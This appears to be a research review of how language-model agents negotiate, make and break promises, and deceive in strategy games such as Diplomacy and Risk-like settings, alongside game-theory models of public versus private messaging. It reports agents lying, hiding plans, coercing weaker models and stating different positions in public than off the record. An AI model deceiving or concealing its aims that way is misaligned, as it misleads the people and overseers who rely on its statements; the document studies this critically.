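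With declarations, the average number of attacks per run rose from 303 to 334, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. But the shared resource ran out less often, ending the game for everybody in 7% of runs instead of 40%. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that declarations reorganised the conflict instead of suppressing it.

### Saying nothing instead of lying

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether their earlier results came from the prompts. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources, pursued goals described in a story and wrote to each other freely. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. The agents' goals were fully aligned, competitive or mixed, and the experiment produced 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

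Deception still occurred in 28.65% of messages among agents with aligned goals, 21.65% among competitive agents and 19.31% in the mixed groups. These figures cannot be compared directly with commitment-breaking rates, because they come from classifying free-form messages rather than checking moves against stated choices.

Agents with the same goals deceived each other most often per message. The gap between them and competitive agents was even larger per opportunity to deceive, because competitive agents withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. Only about one in five deceptive rounds among these agents with the same goals was premeditated, compared with four in five among competitive agents. Fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down.

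The biggest difference from the earlier experiments was that agents usually planned to withhold information instead of making false promises, so between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. The earlier games required every agent to announce a move, so an agent with something to hide could not stay silent. This suggests that the rules of those games partly caused the high rate of planned false promises, but not the agents' willingness to mislead.

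An agent that plans a border raid without announcing it has not broken any commitment, so its commitment-breaking rate is zero. *Age of LLM* (2026), a study of language models in a two-player war game, gives a possible example. When a player built a missile silo, only 14% of the accompanying messages mentioned anything nuclear, while players announced tank production 41% of the time. In 36% of cases, the message accompanying a silo was about something peaceful, such as economic development. The researchers are cautious about calling this concealment, since messages were optional and a model taking several actions might have neglected to mention one.

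## Border promises in games played on a map

In the respect-or-raid game, a raid doesn't move the border. On a map, a raider can keep the land it takes, so a promise to stay behind the line is harder to enforce. Suppose a surprise raid still earns the raider 8 points and leads to permanent war, but the raider also captures a province worth g points in every later round. It then gets 1 + g points in each round of war instead of 1. By the earlier calculation, peace now holds only if δ ≥ 3/(7 − g), where δ is the probability that the game continues after each round.

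If the province is worth nothing (g = 0), the threshold is 43%, as before. It rises to 50% when the province is worth 1 point a round and to 75% when it is worth 3. If the province is worth 4, the raider does as well at war as it did at peace, and retaliation cannot deter it however long the game lasts.

### Pacts and empty provinces in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces, and a power wins by controlling 18 centres. *DipLLM* (2025) explains that each year has a spring and an autumn movement phase, in which players order each army or fleet to hold, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. All orders take effect simultaneously. Units are equally strong, so a player usually needs support to dislodge a defender, and that support often has to come from another power.

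In Diplomacy, players talk before they write their orders. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that talks between two players are private and do not bind later moves, so long-term trust can be critical. DeepMind has studied Diplomacy agents that agree to contracts and then break them, but the players discussed here are general-purpose language models that play without contracts.

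In a non-aggression pact, two powers promise not to attack each other. Many pacts also divide land that neither power holds yet. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes sample messages of this kind. In one, a player acknowledges Russia's dominance from Sweden to St Petersburg and adds, "I have no interests in Scandinavia." The player is both proposing a border and promising to respect it. In another, France offers Turkey neutrality because their empires are far apart. France gives up almost nothing by promising this, since its armies could not reach Turkey for several turns.

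A demilitarised zone is an area that both sides agree to keep their forces out of. France and Italy, for example, might agree to stay out of Piedmont, which lies between Marseilles, a French supply centre, and Venice, an Italian one. If Piedmont is empty, a French army in Marseilles needs two moves to reach Venice. Italy sees the first move and has a turn to respond.

This warning can make a safe border possible. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, no border was safe if the side that struck first won more than 70% of the time. If an empty zone removes that advantage, any division that gives each side at least 3 of the 10 points is safe from a surprise attack.

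The zone still depends on a promise, and each side may fear that the other will enter it first. Diplomacy players can keep a province empty without trusting each other. If both order a unit into it with equal support, the units bounce and stay where they were. Each side gives up the use of one unit for that turn, but neither can enter the province while the other keeps up the arrangement.

### The Alps, 1906

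*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model used the offer of a demilitarised zone to improve its position for an attack. Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot AI, played France, and Devstral-Small, a much weaker model from Mistral, played Italy. In autumn 1906, France had an army in Piedmont, and Italy had armies in Venice and in Tyrolia, to the north.

France told Italy to pull both its armies back to Rome and Trieste. In return, France would move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany, and the two could then "discuss a DMZ in the Alps". If Italy refused, France would attack with all its forces. Italy complied in full. In spring 1908, France invaded, noting in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy.

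The terms had weakened Italy before France broke the peace. Tuscany is an Italian province next to Rome, so the deal brought a French army deeper into the country while Italy gave up its forward positions. Finland feared something similar about the islands Stalin wanted in 1939. France had also promised only to discuss a demilitarised zone, which it could do without accepting one.

Kimi-K2 was on the losing side of a similar bargain when it played Turkey against OpenAI's o3 as Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Turkey agreed, although it could have defended its position, and on the next turn Russia took the city and also moved against Ankara. By autumn 1905, Turkey had no supply centres left. Both games show how a concession made for peace can make the next attack easier. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and gives in to stronger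 ones, but these are two selected games.

### How often France broke its word

Duffy and colleagues measured how reliably four models kept their promises when each played France in eight games. OpenAI's GPT-4o first picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into types. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared each promise with France's next orders.

| Model playing France | Non-aggression or protection | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit or position |
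|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% broken | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The first two types are closest to a promise to respect a border, and every model broke them less often than promises to attack together or support another power. Weighting the two types by how often each model made them gives overall break rates of about 13% for Gemini, 26% for Mistral-Small and Qwen3, and 36% for Kimi-K2.

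Gemini and Kimi-K2 were almost equally unreliable partners in joint attacks, at 60% and 62%. Most of the difference between them came from promises to leave others alone. A player choosing a neighbour would therefore learn little from each model's record in joint attacks.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that would most limit their freedom. But even a player that ignored its promises would produce a similar pattern. Suppose a unit has six possible orders, one of which attacks a neighbour and another of which gives an ally the support it was promised. A player choosing at random would break a no-attack promise 17% of the time and a support promise 83% of the time. With two such units on the border, it would break the no-attack promise 31% of the time.

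Passive play has the same effect. A unit that holds its position cannot invade anybody, but it also fails to join an attack. Many models, especially smaller ones, ordered more than half their units to hold in the basic version of the game. Mistral-Small did so 59% of the time until the researchers rewrote its instructions. The models may therefore have kept some pacts because they were inactive rather than because they showed restraint.

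Some broken promises may have been mistakes. In the researchers' main benchmark, the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The judge counted failure to act as a breach, so it could record a broken promise when a player had tried to help but written the order incorrectly.

### What counted as a promise

The judge's instructions counted implicit agreements such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as promises, so a plan for a joint attack could count even if the other power never agreed to it. Conditional promises also counted. When checking whether France had kept its word, the judge received France's promises and later actions but apparently not the other power's orders. If France promised to stay out of Burgundy as long as Germany did, and Germany went in first, the judge could have recorded France's response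 as a betrayal.

The first of these problems probably raised the breach rates for joint attacks more than those for non-aggression. The timing of the check lowered the recorded breach rates for border promises, because the judge looked only at the next set of orders and a pact is supposed to last longer than that. In the Alps case, France moved its army to Tuscany as promised and invaded three movement phases later, so this method would have recorded a kept promise.

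Duffy and colleagues tested the judging on 50 messages, using three copies of GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness in their output. The copies agreed 84% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.5. Judges that answered at random, but gave each answer as often as these did, would therefore have agreed about 68% of the time. Since all three judges were the same model, the test would miss any mistake they all made.

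France was the only country tracked, and it sits in an unusually safe corner of the board. The models broke promises to immediate neighbours more often than promises to others, perhaps because neighbours have more to take or because France could reach them. Either way, an average that includes pacts with distant powers probably makes promises at a border seem more reliable than they are.

The standard prompt also favoured attack, with instructions for each power to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. Before writing its orders, a model had to summarise what it had agreed to and state whether it intended to follow through, which may have suggested that breaking a deal was a normal option. Under the most aggressive prompt, Mistral-Small's hold rate fell from 59% to 24%. A model's record of respecting borders in this game therefore partly reflects the wording of its instructions.

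### Whether talk held o3 back

Duffy and colleagues found one sign that talking restrains expansion. In their main benchmark, each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small. A game's score is the number of years France survived plus its supply centres at the end, with a bonus for winning early. If France reaches the final year without winning, each extra point is one more supply centre.

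With messages, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers removed messages, o3's lead grew to a statistically significant 3.1 points. Other players had regarded o3 unusually warmly, even when it had a large army. The researchers suggest that these good relationships made o3 reluctant to take land from its friends.

The evidence for this is weak. The lead changed by 2.45 points between the two conditions, but the reported significance levels imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for that change, so it could be due to chance. A lead that is significant in only one condition does not establish that the two conditions differ.

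Even a real change would have two possible explanations. Talk may have held o3 back, or it may have helped Kimi-K2 win land by threatening its neighbours, as it did with Italy. Only the first would mean a more peaceful border. For games without messages, the published comparison gives only the gap between the two models, not their separate scores, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

In another experiment, the researchers tested whether talk could win over enemies. They set up a game in which every other power, played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told Turkey to improve these relationships in a single phase of negotiations. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but lies still succeeded only 11% of the time. The experiment measured how the other powers described their relationship with Turkey, but whether they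 stopped attacking it would have been a better test of peace.

Friendly relations may also fade as one player grows stronger. For every model except Claude Opus 4, players with more supply centres rated the other powers more negatively. The others' views of the growing power stayed closer to neutral, so the stronger side of a border could turn hostile before its neighbour noticed.

### Private deals on twelve territories

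*Cooperate to Compete* uses a simpler map, based on the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories. Ten of these form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints that control movement across the middle. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions. Only two such pairs exist, so at least two players always want the same land.

Players take turns, and each can see only the territories it owns or borders. On its turn, a player can place new troops, start one private conversation of up to eight messages, send troops to help another player, and attack any number of times. No player can attack on its first turn. Players can make deals about non-aggression, shared information, joint attacks or troops, but the rules don't enforce them. Only the first player to complete its objective wins, so even two players who want different regions eventually have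 a reason to stop each other.

Forty people played 82 games, with one person facing three language-model agents in each. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with language models in all four seats. The "reference agents" in the next table are a mix of six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest.

| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
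|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements in each deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations involving deception | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

The agents rarely failed to reach a deal, but this does not show that they had settled who would hold which territory. An agent in these games can accept a deal and quietly ignore it, whereas players who disagree over a line in the battle of the sexes both lose immediately, so failed deals here are not directly comparable with mismatches there.

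The reference agents also put several promises into each deal. If they kept each promise 70.2% of the time, independently of the others, only about 45% of their deals would be kept in full. People made simpler deals and haggled more.

People were significantly less reliable only in the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the paper's summary makes the claim about language-model agents in general. The gap of about 5 points between people and the reference agents could easily be chance. All these rates combine every kind of agreement, and the study gives no separate figure for non-aggression pacts, so 70.2% is not the rate at which agents respected a border.

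Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the reference agents but deceived other players more often. A program checked agreements against later actions, while GPT-5.2 looked for deception in the conversation and the agent's private reasons. Both results can hold because an agent can deceive without breaking a promise. For example, it can promise not to attack the northwest and keep that promise while hiding its plan to take the northeast.

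In one game, the player Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then made alliances with both Blue and Green. It later persuaded Blue to attack Green. Near the end, it used Blue's help to prepare a winning attack on Blue. Yellow's friendly relations with Blue kept their shared border peaceful for a while, but also led to war on Blue's border with Green.

### When one player benefits from talk

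The researchers next changed how a single agent could negotiate, using 162 starting positions. The last column of the table shows the average number of rounds per game in each condition. In a round, every player still in the game takes one turn.

| Change to one agent | Games it won | Agreements it kept | Negotiations in which it deceived | Rounds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% | 8.0 |
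| Barred from negotiating | 12.3% | – | – | 8.0 |
| Told to keep one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% | 9.3 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% | 7.3 |

An agent that could not negotiate won 20 games instead of 36. This is good evidence that talk helps a player win, but it does not show that talk reduces fighting. The other three players still held 11 conversations per game, so they could make peace with each other and concentrate on the silent one. Every game also has just one winner, so one player's win rate can rise only if another's falls.

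The deception result calls for the same caution. Telling one agent to deceive raised its wins from 36 to 53 when its opponents had no such instruction. If all four players became equally good at deception, they could not all win more. They might trust each other less and fight more, or make fewer deals, but this experiment did not test that.

The paper does not report the number of attacks in each condition, so we can't tell directly whether talk reduced them. Game length is a rough indicator, since a game ends when a player conquers their two regions. Games lasted about 15% longer than usual when one agent kept a single partner, and about 10% less when one agent was told to deceive, so steady partnerships may slow conquest and deception may speed it up. But a long game can contain more attacks than a short one, and barring one agent from talking made no difference to game length.

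Another measure compares whom an agent attacked with whom it approached for negotiations. It counts the attacks and approaches for each opponent, divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger counts, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent scores 1 if it attacked only Red and approached only Blue, for example, and 0 if it attacked and approached each opponent equally often. The reference agents averaged 0.93 in the first set of games, compared with 0.85 for people.

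A high score can come partly from attacking much more often than negotiating, so it doesn't show that agents seldom attack the players they talk to. For example, an agent that negotiated with Red three times and attacked it 12 times would score 0.75, even though Red was its only target for both. Even if agents do seldom attack the players they talk to, they may be choosing to talk to players they had no plans to attack, so the talks may not have prevented any attacks.

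### Declaring attacks in a shared world

Bhandary and colleagues compared games in which nobody could announce an attack with games in which everybody could. Letting agents announce attacks made the shared resource much less likely to run out but did not reduce attacks. Each agent was connected to about five neighbours in a network, and a winning attacker took its neighbour's industry. The agents had no territory to divide.

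Some of the games with declarations also gave agents permission to lie or showed them how truthful their neighbours had been, but these additions do not explain why fewer agents survived than in the silent games. Without either addition, only 26% of agents survived, compared with 65% in the silent games. Each addition was associated with higher survival, but even with both, only 47% survived.

The small rise in attacks is harder to interpret. A run ended early if the resource ran out, which happened much more often in silent runs, so agents that could make declarations probably had more time to attack. Their attack rate per turn might not have risen at all, though so many agents died that fewer were also left to carry out attacks.

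Under the rules, conflict could help conserve the shared resource because combat destroys armies on both sides, and armies use up the resource unless enough green industry offsets them. If an agent with eight units of military force attacks one with five, each loses five, and the attacker can seize up to three units of industry. The ten lost units no longer use up the resource. In an earlier set of runs, letting agents see their neighbours' strength nearly tripled attacks, yet the share of the resource left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%.

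Extinction risk is therefore a poor measure of peace at the border. An announcement such as "I will attack agent 7" might help the group survive by directing its violence, without making agent 7 any safer.

### Greenland without a separate channel for talk

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates a dispute over a real territory, Greenland, but has little bearing on cheap talk. Eight language models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, including a direct offer, economic pressure, a military threat and an aggressive public statement.

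Making a statement is one of the moves in this game. A player who makes an aggressive statement gives up another action, and the statement itself affects payoffs, so it is not cheap talk in Farrell's sense. The researchers varied the wording of the scenario, the language of the prompt and Russia's role, but never whether the players could send messages.

The results do show that a scenario's wording can matter a lot. In the English games, escalating actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The rate was 10.9% when the prompt emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. Even these figures call for caution, because Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 English games as mock runs, in which a program replaced the models.

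### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have changed only whether language-model agents can send messages while they repeatedly draw and defend borders on a map. Chupilkin compared games with and without messages, but the agents had no land to divide. *Age of LLM* had a map and offered ceasefires that the rules enforced, but its players could always send messages.

Duffy and colleagues' program can run Diplomacy with or without messages, so it already provides most of what researchers need to test whether messages help players agree on borders and avoid conflict. Researchers could give all seven powers the same instructions in both versions, then count attacks on neighbours, supply centres that change hands and powers eliminated. They could also ask each player privately where it thinks its borders run. If two neighbours gave the same answer more often when they could talk, messages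 would have helped them agree on a border, whether or not they later respected it.

Researchers would need many more than 20 games per condition. If the 2.45-point change in o3's lead over Kimi-K2 is real, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 200 games per model with messages and another 200 without. The 20-game benchmark cost between $15 and $250 per model in 2025, so 200 games with messages would have cost up to about $2,500 per model. Attack counts may vary less than final scores, in which case fewer games would be enough.

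## Public announcements and private messages

Chupilkin's agents wrote to a shared public log, but those games had only two players, so a public message reached the same agent a private one would have. The difference matters when an agent has two neighbours, because a private promise can reach only one of them.

If an agent publicly announces that its army will stay home, all its neighbours hear the same promise and can compare it with what the agent does next. They would also notice if it publicly told one of them something else. Shi and colleagues made all announcements public in their five-agent groups. In private messages, an agent can give up a village to one neighbour without every other neighbour asking for one too, and it can offer each neighbour what that neighbour values most. It can also promise the same province to two neighbours. All talks in *Cooperate to Compete* were private,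 which helped Yellow ally with both Blue and Green and then turn one against the other.

### One army and two neighbours

Suppose agent A has one army and shares borders with B and C. The army is equally likely to face either of them, and only A knows which. Each neighbour can guard its border or stand down. If the neighbour facing the army stands down, A gains 3, because a raid becomes easy. If the other neighbour stands down, A gains 5, because A's undefended border is then safe.

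A tells B that the army faces C, and tells C that the army faces B. One message is true, but neither neighbour knows whether it got the true one.

| What the neighbours believe | Neighbour facing the army | Neighbour on the undefended side | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each believes the army faces the other | Stands down | Stands down | 8 |
| Both believe the truth | Guards | Stands down | 5 |
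| Both believe the same lie | Stands down | Guards | 3 |

A would like the first row, but B has no reason to believe A's message. A wants B to stand down no matter where the army is, so it would send B the same message either way. The same is true of C.

Now suppose A can speak only where both B and C can hear. It has to make the same claim to both, and whatever reassures B will alarm C. A gets 5 from telling the truth and 3 from lying, so it tells the truth and both neighbours can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, use the term "mutual discipline" for cases where both listeners can trust a public announcement even though neither could trust a private message.

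In their general test, v is what A gains if B believes the truth instead of the lie, and w is what A gains if C does. A private claim to B is credible if v is at least zero wherever the army is, and a private claim to C is credible if the same holds for w. A public claim is credible if it holds for v + w.

| | v (from B) | w (from C) | v + w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army faces B | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Army faces C | 5 | −3 | 2 |

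Each neighbour's column contains a negative number, so A's private claims aren't credible, but both sums are positive, so its public claims are. If a surprise raid were worth 5 and a safe border only 3, both sums would be −2 and A's public claims wouldn't be credible either.

### When a second listener does harm

A claim that is credible in private can also lose its credibility when another party is listening. Suppose B is now A's ally, and A gains 2 points if B knows whether the army is facing C or is somewhere else. In private, A has no reason to mislead B. But if C can hear as well, A loses the 3 points from a surprise raid by admitting that the army faces C. Telling the truth would leave A 1 point worse off, so A would hide it and B could no longer trust what it heard. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If A gained 4 points from B's knowledge instead, telling the truth would leave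 A 1 point better off. A would then be truthful in public, and C would learn something that A could not have credibly told it in private.

However, if A would be honest with each neighbour separately, A will also be honest in public, because v and w are then never negative, so their sum isn't negative either.

Farrell and Gibbons suggest treaty negotiations as an example of subversion. If negotiators had to make every statement in public, they might speak to please the public at home and tell each other nothing of substance. This could easily happen in border talks, where the concession that would settle the dispute is often the one a government least wants its public to hear about.

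A speaker may also prefer that nobody learns anything. In the first example, a neighbour that is unsure where the army is will guard its border if it would lose more than twice as much by being caught unguarded as by guarding. If both neighbours guard, A gets nothing, so it gains from telling the truth in public. If the loss from guarding is large enough that both stand down when unsure, A gets 8 by saying nothing and would refuse to make a public statement. In an example from Farrell and Gibbons, a boss with two candidates for one promotion keeps both from leaving by not revealing who will get it.

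Their model leaves out reputation and communication between the listeners. If B and C compared messages, they would see that A had contradicted itself. But B's account of A's message is also cheap talk, and C should be wary of it if B would benefit from sending C's soldiers to the wrong place.

The results also depend on the claims being unverifiable. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, found that if the speaker can prove its statements, mutual discipline disappears and mutual subversion becomes possible. In mutual subversion, the speaker reveals everything to each listener in private but not to both in public. An agent that could let its neighbours inspect its army would be in Koessler's setting.

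*Going Public* (2026) proves that in a group vote, public messages can achieve anything that private ones can. The voters in that setting vote the same way whatever a private message says, so private messages have no advantage over public ones. The result does not carry over to borders because, as the ally example shows, B acts on what A tells it in private.

People seem to respond to a second audience roughly as Farrell and Gibbons predict. In the laboratory experiment in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, adding a listener changed communication in the predicted direction, and departures from the theory tended to disappear as participants gained experience.

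### When word of a promise gets out

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies how leaks of private messages affect two groups with short memories. In each encounter, an old player from one group and a young player from the other play a stag hunt in which each can attack or hold back. Each group is permanently either normal or bad, and bad groups always attack. The old player remembers only whether the opponent it met in its youth seemed to attack, and this memory may be wrong. Before they move, the old player can send the young one a private reassurance.

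The sender gives something up to send the reassurance, so it is not cheap talk. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov show that a message from the old player that required no sacrifice would carry no information in their model because, as Aumann pointed out, even a sender about to attack wants the listener to hold back.

The reassurance leaks with some probability, along with what the two players then did. Everyone in later periods can see the most recent leaked attempt at peace. If both players held back, later players know that both groups are normal, since a bad group would have attacked. They can then expect peace, so they hold back too. If the leaked attempt ended in an attack, later players may all expect more attacks, and their best reply is to attack too. They stop trying to make peace, so no success ever replaces the failure on the record. Either outcome can become permanent, however small the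 chance of a leak, and conflict can last even when both groups are normal.

Whether to negotiate in public therefore depends on how the audience would react. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend publicity if later players, perhaps with the help of institutions, will reliably settle into peace after one visible success. Otherwise they recommend back-channels, because a failure that only two players know about cannot convince the others that peace is hopeless.

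They also argue that private reassurance prevents some conflicts without prolonging the others, but their proof has two mistakes. First, they say that a player with a good memory of the other group gains less from sending a reassurance than one with a bad memory. Their formula implies the opposite, because the player with the good memory is more likely to be facing a normal opponent, who might respond. Second, when reassurance is inexpensive, their normal sender offers it and then attacks. The listener would foresee this and attack too, so the sender would have wasted its money.

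The argument about lasting peace and lasting conflict is stronger. Both are equilibria of a repeated stag hunt between normal groups even without a public record, which players use only to judge which one to expect. This argument should also apply when messages are free, because the record includes players' actions as well as their promises. In games between language models, the researchers decide how long the record lasts.

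### What models write off the record

Language models change what they write depending on who they are told will read it. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents debated for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to disagree. At each turn, an agent first stated its position in a note that it was told the other agent would never see. It then stated its position publicly, and only the public statement went into the shared history.

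In some debates, the prompt gave the first agent a reason to agree with the second, such as a past favour or a grant application that needed the second agent's support, but no prompt told it to agree. The first agent's public and private positions differed in 2.8% of turns without this pressure and 39.9% with it. When the background instead gave the agent a reason to stick to its role, the positions differed in 0.5% of turns. So asking for both public and private statements, or adding background, was not enough to make the positions differ often.

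The ten models varied widely in how often their public and off-the-record positions differed. Under pressure, the two differed in more than 90% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly kept disagreeing openly. When GPT-5.4 expected to need the other agent's help in future, it always agreed in public but agreed off the record only a third of the time. Agents explained why in some of their notes. One wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee" out of regard for its sponsor, although it still found the evidence for the promotion insufficient.

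The 39.9% figure comes from only three scenarios and could be quite different for other decisions. In this experiment, a "public" statement is visible to one other agent and an off-the-record note goes to no player, so the results do not show how a public announcement differs from a private message to a neighbour. The agents also make no move at the end, so we do not know which of the two statements would better predict what an agent would do.

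A weak agent that depends on a strong neighbour might publicly accept the river as the border while still writing privately that the ridge is the fair line. The neighbour would think the dispute was settled, but the agreement might last only as long as the weak agent depended on it.

### The same agents with different channels

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares public announcements with private messages within one study, which isolates the effect of the channel. Without it, we would have to compare private deals in one study with public announcements in another, and those studies also differ in their games, their models and what they count as a broken promise.

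Groups of five copies of the same model played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.32 of each token it contributed. Depending on the condition, agents could send public messages, private messages to one recipient, both, or neither. The table shows how often agents contributed anything, and its last row gives the average contribution.

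| Model | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% | 99.5% | 31.5% | 93% |
| Grok 3 | 4.5% | 95% | 77.5% | 95% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 55.5% | 15.5% | 62% |
| Average | 59% | 92% | 70% | 92% |
| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

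Public messages helped much more than private ones, and adding private messages to public ones made almost no difference on average. The percentages don't show changes in how much agents contributed. Claude agents contributed in every round of every condition, but gave 10 tokens without messages and all 20 with public messages.

Gemini cooperated less with private messages than with no messages, which led Seyedin and colleagues to conclude that private messages can be worse than silence, but the difference may be chance. The researchers tested the models without messages in two experiments. Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time in the one used for this comparison and 96% in the other, while DeepSeek fell from 97% to 64%. The average across all six models was similar in both, at 59% and 63%, so the overall benefit of public messages is more reliable than any one model's result. The 21-point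 gap between public and private messages is less reliable because more than half of it comes from Gemini.

A private message also reached only one player, while a public message reached all four other players, so an agent in the private condition heard from one other agent on average instead of four. Public messages may have worked better because everyone knew that everyone had heard them, or because each agent received more of them.

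We cannot tell from the experiment whether agents made incompatible promises in private, because the researchers checked only public messages against later contributions. In other versions of the game, agents elected a manager who could hand out rewards, and candidates could privately offer a reward for a vote. Both sides honoured only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish. The voter broke 39% and the manager 33%. The researchers did not test the same deals in public, so we cannot say that secrecy caused agents to break them.

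An agent in a public goods game also can't single out one neighbour, because everyone shares the pool equally. The game with one army and two borders would be a more direct test. Researchers could let A send separate private messages to its neighbours, B and C, so that A reached as many agents as it would with a public announcement, and then count how often A told them different things.

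## How agents respond to broken promises, and what enforcement adds

An agent has little reason to stop telling its two neighbours different things, or to keep a promise to respect the border, unless others treat it differently once they find out. The earlier result that peace can hold when the chance of another round is at least 3/7 assumes that a raid ends the peace for good. If South respects the border whatever North does, North gets 8 in every round by raiding and 5 by keeping its promise, however long the game lasts. But if South never forgives, one accidental raid ends the peace permanently. Language models have shown both unconditional cooperation and permanent retaliation.

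### Agents that keep trusting a liar

El Mir and colleagues put scripted liars into their four-player stag hunt. Each liar broadcast "stag" every round and then hunted hare. The other players were language models that could see every earlier word, move and payoff. The full study ran 720 games of five rounds with six model families. The table shows how many of the language models hunted stag in the main group, which consisted of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

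| Liars in the group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always hunt hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

A stag hunt needs all four players, so a group with a constant liar always fails, and the others would do better to hunt hare for 3 points. Most models gave up on stag after a single betrayal, but about a third were still hunting it at the end.

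The models differed sharply in how they responded to betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good after the first betrayal in all 32 of their games with one constant liar. Qwen did so in two of 15 and Llama in three of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 per round on average, almost exactly what a player would get by trusting the liar once and never again. Qwen and Llama earned 0.45.

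El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents detected the betrayal within a round and that many cooperated anyway. In one example, Qwen noted that the same player had hunted hare in earlier rounds, but reasoned that the repeated cooperative messages might show growing trust. However, Qwen and Llama mentioned betrayal in only 16% to 21% of their explanations, compared with 88% to 92% for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shares are only a rough guide because they include games without a liar, but the models that kept cooperating may often have paid little attention to how the other player had acted in earlier rounds.

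A model's response also varied with the size of its group. In all 27 four-player games with one constant liar, GPT-4o settled permanently on hunting hare, though in 12 of them it had hunted hare from the first round, before anyone lied. In groups of five and six, it switched permanently in only 10 of 27 games.

The liar had no good reason to lie in this game. It earned 3 per round, while players in groups without a liar averaged 8. The liar that hunted hare half the time earned 2.64, less than it would have earned by always hunting hare. The researchers describe this as an 11% advantage over the others, but with 20 games, that gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a saboteur. A neighbour that profits from raids would have more reason to keep the models' trust between betrayals.

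### Telling agents what they cannot see

El Mir and colleagues found earlier that cooperation collapsed when the prompt told agents about a limit on whom they could hear. The same happened in a star network, where one central player hears everybody and the others hear only the centre. All four players hunted stag in 80% of rounds when the prompt did not mention the limit, and in none when it did.

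The prompts differed in other ways, though. The version that disclosed the network instructed agents to consider what unseen players might have said, and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other version also hid the past moves of players whose messages an agent could not see. Even when all the agents could hear each other, the group succeeded in 70% of rounds with the prompt that disclosed the network and 100% with the other, so the wording probably caused part of the collapse.

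When the researchers added a constant liar to the star network, the other players hunted stag 13% of the time if the liar was at the centre and 28% if it was not, compared with 50% when all players could hear each other. The researchers argue that lies and a limited network compound each other. But in the disclosed star, players hunted stag 24% of the time even without a liar, and adding one away from the centre made no measurable difference. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the network prompt.

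Agents at a border cannot punish a raid they do not see, but warning them that they may miss one could stop them from cooperating before anybody has raided. Nobody tested a liar in the undisclosed network, where some players could not have seen what it did.

### Agents that never forgive

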